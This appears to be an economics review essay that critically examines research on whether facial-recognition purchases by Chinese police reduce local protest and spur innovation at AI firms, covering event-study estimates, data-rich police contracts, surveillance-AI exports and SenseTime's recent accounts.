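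### Displaced and unreported protests

Even if police use what they buy, fewer events in one prefecture may not mean fewer events in China. Unpaid workers from a closely watched city might take their protest to the provincial capital or wait a few months. Protests that move would exaggerate the estimated effect, because unrest would fall in the prefecture with more AI and rise in the one used for comparison. Researchers could test for this by checking whether weather conducive to protest raises unrest more in a prefecture when its neighbours have large AI stocks.

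Some protests may also have gone unreported, particularly if local governments that invest in surveillance also suppress local news. Censorship appears to have lowered the counts in the China Dissent Monitor, for which the American pro-democracy organisation Freedom House (2026) collects protests and other acts of dissent from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. The monitor recorded 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. In February, the internet regulator had ordered platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by 50%, and attributes much of the drop in recorded events to this order. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the monitor's latest issue, gives 948 events for the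 third quarter, still 33% fewer than a year earlier. Both falls are larger than the 25% effect in the Chinese prefectures, but the actual number of protests may have changed little or not at all.

The counts had been rising before the censorship campaign. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2026) reports 5,343 events for 2025, up 44% from 3,704 in 2024. This followed more than a decade of growing police investment in cameras and software, so surveillance has not ended public protest in China. The rise does not contradict the weather result, because protests might have increased even more without the technology.

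Many of these protesters may also have little reason to fear being recognised. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44% of the events and homeowners another 27%. Construction workers who demand unpaid wages generally have to tell their employer who they are. Facial recognition seems more useful against people who want to stay anonymous, or against organisers whom the police already know. Its effect on protest may therefore depend heavily on what people are protesting about.

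### Prediction and the protests of 2022

Some claims about AI and autocracy assume that software can predict who will cause trouble, not just recognise known faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that autocrats who rely on such predictions face a "calibration dilemma". If the police set a low threshold for calling someone a risk, they harass many innocent people and create new grievances, but if they set a high one, they miss real opponents.

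The arithmetic is hard to escape because real opponents are rare. In one of the authors' examples, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are genuine threats. It would probably flag all ten, but also about 10,000 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is:

$$\frac{0.99\times 10}{0.99\times 10 + 0.01\times 999{,}990}\approx 0.001$$

Only about one alarm in a thousand would be right. Better software would reduce false alarms, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it cannot remove the dilemma. They say people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors. According to a summary quoted on Programmable Mutter, Eddie Yang similarly found in an unpublished study that China's AI surveillance predicts political trouble poorly without data from other sources, because citizens censor themselves.

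This argument only partly undermines the weather result. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm the identity of people the state already has on file, and the main purpose of facial recognition is to match faces to a list. They also rely on examples and hypothetical numbers, and don't estimate how surveillance changed the amount of protest. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that police can use AI to find unknown dissidents in advance, but less reason to doubt that it helps police deal with those they already know about.

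Their main example is China's response to Covid-19. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the health codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The codes were a simpler technology than facial recognition, but the case shows that digital controls can block a particular protest. The incident also angered people and made the system look like a political weapon. That November, protests against lockdowns broke out in several cities, and demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper. In their account, a surveillance system built to identify individuals had difficulty containing a crowd with a shared grievance. The government lifted most restrictions in December, but the authorities also detained or pressured some protesters.

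The weather estimates do not cover the 2022 protests, because the unrest data end in 2020. The quarter fixed effects and the exclusion of national events also remove most nationwide unrest from the comparison. The result therefore applies to local unrest that police in one prefecture might contain, and is little evidence of whether facial recognition can stop a protest movement that spreads across the country.

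## Firm records: police contracts and new software

To test whether police contracts make firms more inventive, Beraja and colleagues tracked the software that facial-recognition firms registered before and after their first politically motivated contract. They used only first contracts because a firm that does well on one contract is more likely to win the next.

### Before and after the first contract

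Their event study estimates this equation:

$$y_{it} = \sum_T \beta_{1T}\,T_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the number of products that firm *i* has registered up to quarter *t*. *T* counts the quarters before or after the contract, and each value of *T* has its own coefficient. The fixed effects γ are now for firms instead of prefectures.

Eight quarters after the contract, firms have 10.7 (3.7) more products than the model would predict without it. Of the additional products, 3.5 (1.5) are for government, 5.1 (2.4) are commercial, and the rest have no clear customer. The gain is about 48% of the 22 products that the average firm had registered before its contract. Firms took their whole previous history to produce those 22, so the 48% is not an increase in how fast they wrote software.

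The gain in commercial software matters most for the argument, because some of the government software may simply be what the police ordered. Winning firms hold almost 26 public security contracts on average, so part of the two-year gain probably comes from later contracts. The estimate is best understood as the effect of entering the police market rather than of winning a single contract.

"AI-tocracy" labels a public security contract "politically motivated" if it was signed after a quarter in which unrest in the buyer's prefecture was above the median. This label overstates the evidence, because nobody observed the buyers' reasons. Unrest counts are so skewed that the median is probably very low, and a single reported threat might exceed it. The estimates for police purchases also suggest that average unrest explains only about 5% of contracts, so the police would probably have signed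 most of the contracts with this label anyway.

Beraja and colleagues also compared these contracts with public security contracts signed after quieter quarters. Firms' commercial output rose at least as much after the politically motivated contracts, so the researchers conclude that political motives do not hold back commercial work. But the comparison also gives little reason to think that unrest itself helps the firms, since selling to the police seems to help them with or without a recent protest.

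### Would the winners have grown anyway?

Firm fixed effects remove a constant gap in the number of products, but *y* is a running total, so a firm that writes five products a quarter will pull steadily ahead of one that writes three, even if neither wins a contract. Firms that win contracts do differ from other firms. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) used the same list of firms and found that those with government contracts had average capital of $22.8 million, against $5.1 million for the rest, and were more than four years older.

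The case for a causal effect therefore depends heavily on what happened before the contracts. The researchers found no significant difference in the level or trend of software output during the previous two years. This is good evidence that police weren't simply choosing firms that were already ahead, since a steady lead should have been visible in those years. But police may have chosen firms that were about to expand, perhaps because those firms had just hired engineers or finished a promising product. A stronger test would compare winners with losing bidders, whose bids the procurement database lists for some contracts.

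Differences in when firms win their first contracts can also bias an ordinary regression. If one firm wins in 2015 and another in 2017, the regression partly uses the first as a comparison for the second, although the 2015 contract may still be raising the first firm's output. The second firm's gain then looks too small. To avoid this, the researchers gave firms without contracts 1,000 times the weight of the winners, so that the common trend comes almost entirely from firms that no contract had affected. The estimate rises to 13.1 (3.0). The weighting fixes the timing problem, but it makes the estimate rely even more on a comparison with younger and smaller firms.

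In another version, the researchers used weather-predicted unrest to decide which contracts count as politically motivated. The gain is then 9.3 (2.1) products, including 3.7 (1.1) commercial ones. This eases the worry that protests happen where the technology industry is booming. However, the weather affects only how they label a contract and has no obvious influence on which firm wins it, so the concern about how police choose firms remains.

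### Police contracts and hospital contracts

Any government contract might bring a firm money, prestige and useful connections. To isolate what is special about the police, the researchers added firms whose first contract was with a non-police body, such as a hospital, in an equally restive place:

$$y_{it} = \sum_T \beta_{1T}\,T_{it} + \sum_T \beta_{2T}\,(T_{it}\times \text{PublicSecurity}_i) + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

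PublicSecurity is 1 if a firm's first contract came from a public security office and 0 otherwise. β₁ measures the change after a hospital or school contract, and β₂ measures how much larger the change is after a police contract. Economists call this a triple difference because it compares firms before and after a contract, with and without a contract, and by type of buyer. The table shows β₂ after eight quarters.

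| Version | All software | Government | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded unrest | 9.8 (3.4) | 2.2 (1.3) | 5.5 (2.2) |
| Recorded unrest, size controls | 4.0 (3.8) | −0.1 (1.5) | 2.0 (1.6) |
| Recorded unrest, reweighted | 7.9 (2.4) | 1.4 (1.1) | 4.5 (1.5) |
| Predicted unrest | 7.5 (1.9) | 2.4 (0.8) | 3.2 (1.0) |
| Predicted unrest, size controls | 4.1 (1.7) | 1.5 (0.9) | 1.6 (0.6) |
| Predicted unrest, reweighted | 6.4 (1.6) | 2.0 (0.8) | 2.8 (0.8) |

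The extra gain from a police contract falls from 9.8 products to 4.0 when the researchers control for the size of the firm and the contract, and is then indistinguishable from zero. They argue that contract value is one way police contracts help firms, so controlling for it removes part of the effect they want to measure.

Money may explain the fall, but so may the firm's size before the contract, which the contract cannot have caused. The control is an index that includes both, so their effects cannot be separated. If money is the explanation, a hospital contract of the same value might increase innovation as much as a police contract. With the size controls, firms that won contracts from hospitals and other non-police bodies also gained 4.6 (1.9) products.

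With size controls, the version using predicted unrest gives almost the same figure, 4.1, with a much smaller standard error. About four products over two years is therefore a more cautious estimate of the advantage specific to police contracts. Even this may be slightly too high, because in the size-controlled estimates with recorded unrest, firms that later won police contracts were 0.9 (0.6) commercial products behind the comparison firms eight quarters before the contract. If the baseline is the quarter just before signing, as is usual, these firms had begun to catch up before they won the contract. With predicted unrest, this earlier gap almost disappears.

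The results for government software are weak, with only two of the six estimates significant at the 5% level. This seems odd, since police work should produce police software first. One possible explanation is that government software also includes products for public hospitals and schools, so both groups would register more of it.

Beraja and colleagues report similar results when they leave out contracts with ambiguous buyers, contracts from Xinjiang, or contracts from a firm's home province. The last check makes local favouritism a less likely explanation for the gain.

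### Government data

If police contracts have a special advantage, access to police video and other government data is the most likely reason. Beraja and colleagues described how extra government data, $d_g$, might change a firm's commercial output, $q_c$:

$$\frac{\Delta q_c}{\Delta d_g} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial d_g}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial d_p}\frac{\Delta d_p}{\Delta d_g} + \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial s}\frac{\Delta s}{\Delta d_g} + \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial n_c}\frac{\Delta n_c}{\Delta d_g}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

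$F_c$ is the firm's ability to turn its inputs into commercial software. The direct effect, from reusing government data in commercial products, is positive. The indirect effects can be positive or negative. A firm may build better tools for managing data, *s*, which help all its products. But it may also collect less private data, $d_p$, or move staff and equipment, $n_c$, away from commercial work.

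To estimate the total effect, the researchers compared police contracts with one another, which removes any benefit common to all of them. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture had more surveillance cameras per person than the median when the police signed it, and data-scarce otherwise. After three years, firms with a data-rich first contract had released 1.9 (0.6) more commercial products than firms with a data-scarce one, an increase of 20% on their output before the contract. They had also released 2.9 (0.6) more government products.

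Firms with data-scarce contracts gained 5.8 (0.4) commercial products over the same period. The additional data therefore accounts for about a quarter of the 7.7 products gained after a data-rich contract. Data may account for more, because even a data-scarce contract probably comes with some video, but most of the gain could have other causes.

Firms seemed to value data-rich contracts, since more of them bid and their bids were lower. But the study has no record of data changing hands, so it uses camera density to measure how rich in data a contract is. Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, questioned this measure with an example. If Harbin has 10.6 million people and 100,000 cameras, and Daqing has 2.9 million people and 50,000 cameras, a contract in Daqing counts as richer in data, although Harbin's cameras probably film more people. The published paper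 reports similar results using the total number of cameras. It defends density by arguing that repeated images of the same face make better training data.

Bombardini also noticed that in the draft, commercial and government software rose by almost the same amount at the same time. Reusing police data in a product for shops should take some time, whereas a firm that was just expanding would release more of everything at once. The published estimates differ more in size, but both kinds of software still grow together. Bombardini suggested comparing uses for which the data is more or less shareable, which would help distinguish the two explanations. If street video is the cause, products that don't analyze faces should benefit little from it.

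### Firms without contracts

Beraja and colleagues also checked whether the winners' gains came at the expense of firms that never won a contract:

| Event | All software after 8 quarters | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest in the firm's home prefecture | 24.0 (10.1) | 9.8 (4.7) |
| Politically motivated contract for another firm based in the same prefecture | 0.003 (0.071) | 0.047 (0.046) |
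| Politically motivated contract for another subsidiary of the same parent | −0.5 (0.4) | 1.4 (0.3) |

Firms without a contract gained 24 products after local unrest, more than twice the gain among the winners. It is hard to believe that a contract helps firms that didn't win it more than the firms that did. This gain also follows unrest rather than a contract, so the likelier explanation is that protests and software both increase in fast-growing cities. The result should not count as evidence of spillovers.

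The comparison of firms based in the same prefecture is much more informative. Its estimate is very precise and close to zero, which suggests that winners neither harm nor help their neighbours. Among subsidiaries of the same parent, commercial software rises while total software falls slightly. These changes imply a drop of about 1.8 products in the general category, so these firms may have changed what they wrote, or how they described it, without producing more.

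These comparisons would also miss any losses further away, such as an engineer leaving a translation company in another city to join a facial-recognition firm. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether facial recognition drew resources from other kinds of AI. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman warned in an earlier working paper, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), that demand from surveillance states may promote growth but also distort innovation and crowd out resources. The evidence supports an increase in facial-recognition software, but not necessarily in AI innovation overall.

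### Quality and exports

The event-study results are similar when the researchers count only new products and major versions, so small updates do not explain the gain. They also hold for software that recognises faces in video, which is harder than matching still images. Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government test of facial-recognition accuracy, which shows that the country's best firms had reached the frontier but not that police contracts were the reason.

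Exports are the study's main evidence on this point. Firms whose first contract was politically motivated were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with other public contracts in restive places. The standard errors are 1.7 to 1.9 points, so the evidence is borderline. Beraja and colleagues describe the effect as a tripling, because only 1% of firms with politically motivated contracts exported between 2014 and 2021.

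An increase of more than three points is impossible if only 1% of the firms ever exported and every firm counts equally. The likely explanation is that the regression weights each firm by its number of subsidiaries. If one firm in a hundred exports and has four subsidiaries, while the others have one each, the exporter has a weight of 4 out of 103, or 3.9%. The tripling compares a weighted increase with an unweighted share, so it is weak evidence about a typical firm. There were at most 1,095 winners, so 1% is at most about 11 companies, and a few large groups could produce the whole result.

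*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, has much better data on exports. It identifies 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by Chinese exporters and 215 by American ones. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points (10) more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. The United States showed no such tendency.

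Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years with more unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest increased the chance by 7 to 10 percentage points, with standard errors of 4 to 5. Beraja and colleagues found no similar increase in mature democracies, or in imports from the United States. The pattern resembles the one in Chinese prefectures, but the data are annual, so they don't show whether the unrest or the purchase came first within a year.

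The data on deals come from press releases and news reports, and American firms may be less willing to announce sales to autocracies. This is a smaller concern because the main comparisons between China and other exporters hold without the United States. Police demand at home and China's subsidies for its AI industry may both have helped Chinese firms do so well, but the study does not separate their effects.

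### SenseTime after the surveillance boom

The contract data end in 2019, and the event study follows firms for only two years after a contract. A stable AI-tocracy would need state demand to sustain innovation for much longer. SenseTime is one of China's best-known facial-recognition companies, and its recent accounts give some idea of what can happen later.

SenseTime (2026) reported revenue of RMB2.91 billion for the first half of 2026, up 23% on a year earlier. Generative AI, which produces text, images and video, brought in almost 80% of it. Facial recognition and all other products made up about a fifth. Based on the figures in 杨 (2026), *商汤上市以来首度盈利*, revenue from these other products grew by about 8%, compared with 28% for generative AI. In a November update, SenseTime (2026) reported that generative AI revenue had more than doubled in the third quarter.

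The company also made its first profit since its stock-market listing, RMB620 million. But 杨 attributes this partly to higher valuations of businesses that SenseTime had incubated or invested in, and it still made an adjusted loss of RMB390 million. According to Caixin's *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026), SenseTime was also owed RMB3.26 billion in bills more than three years old, which is more than its revenue for the half-year. If local governments owe much of this money, their contracts were a weaker stimulus than the number signed suggests.

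SenseTime's shift to generative AI is compatible with the spillovers the study describes. Police work may have paid for engineers and computers that the company now uses for this work, and government agencies may be among its new customers. But its growth no longer seems to depend on selling facial recognition to the police. One company cannot represent all 1,095 winners, and extending the contract and software records beyond 2019 would show whether the others also came to depend less on police sales.
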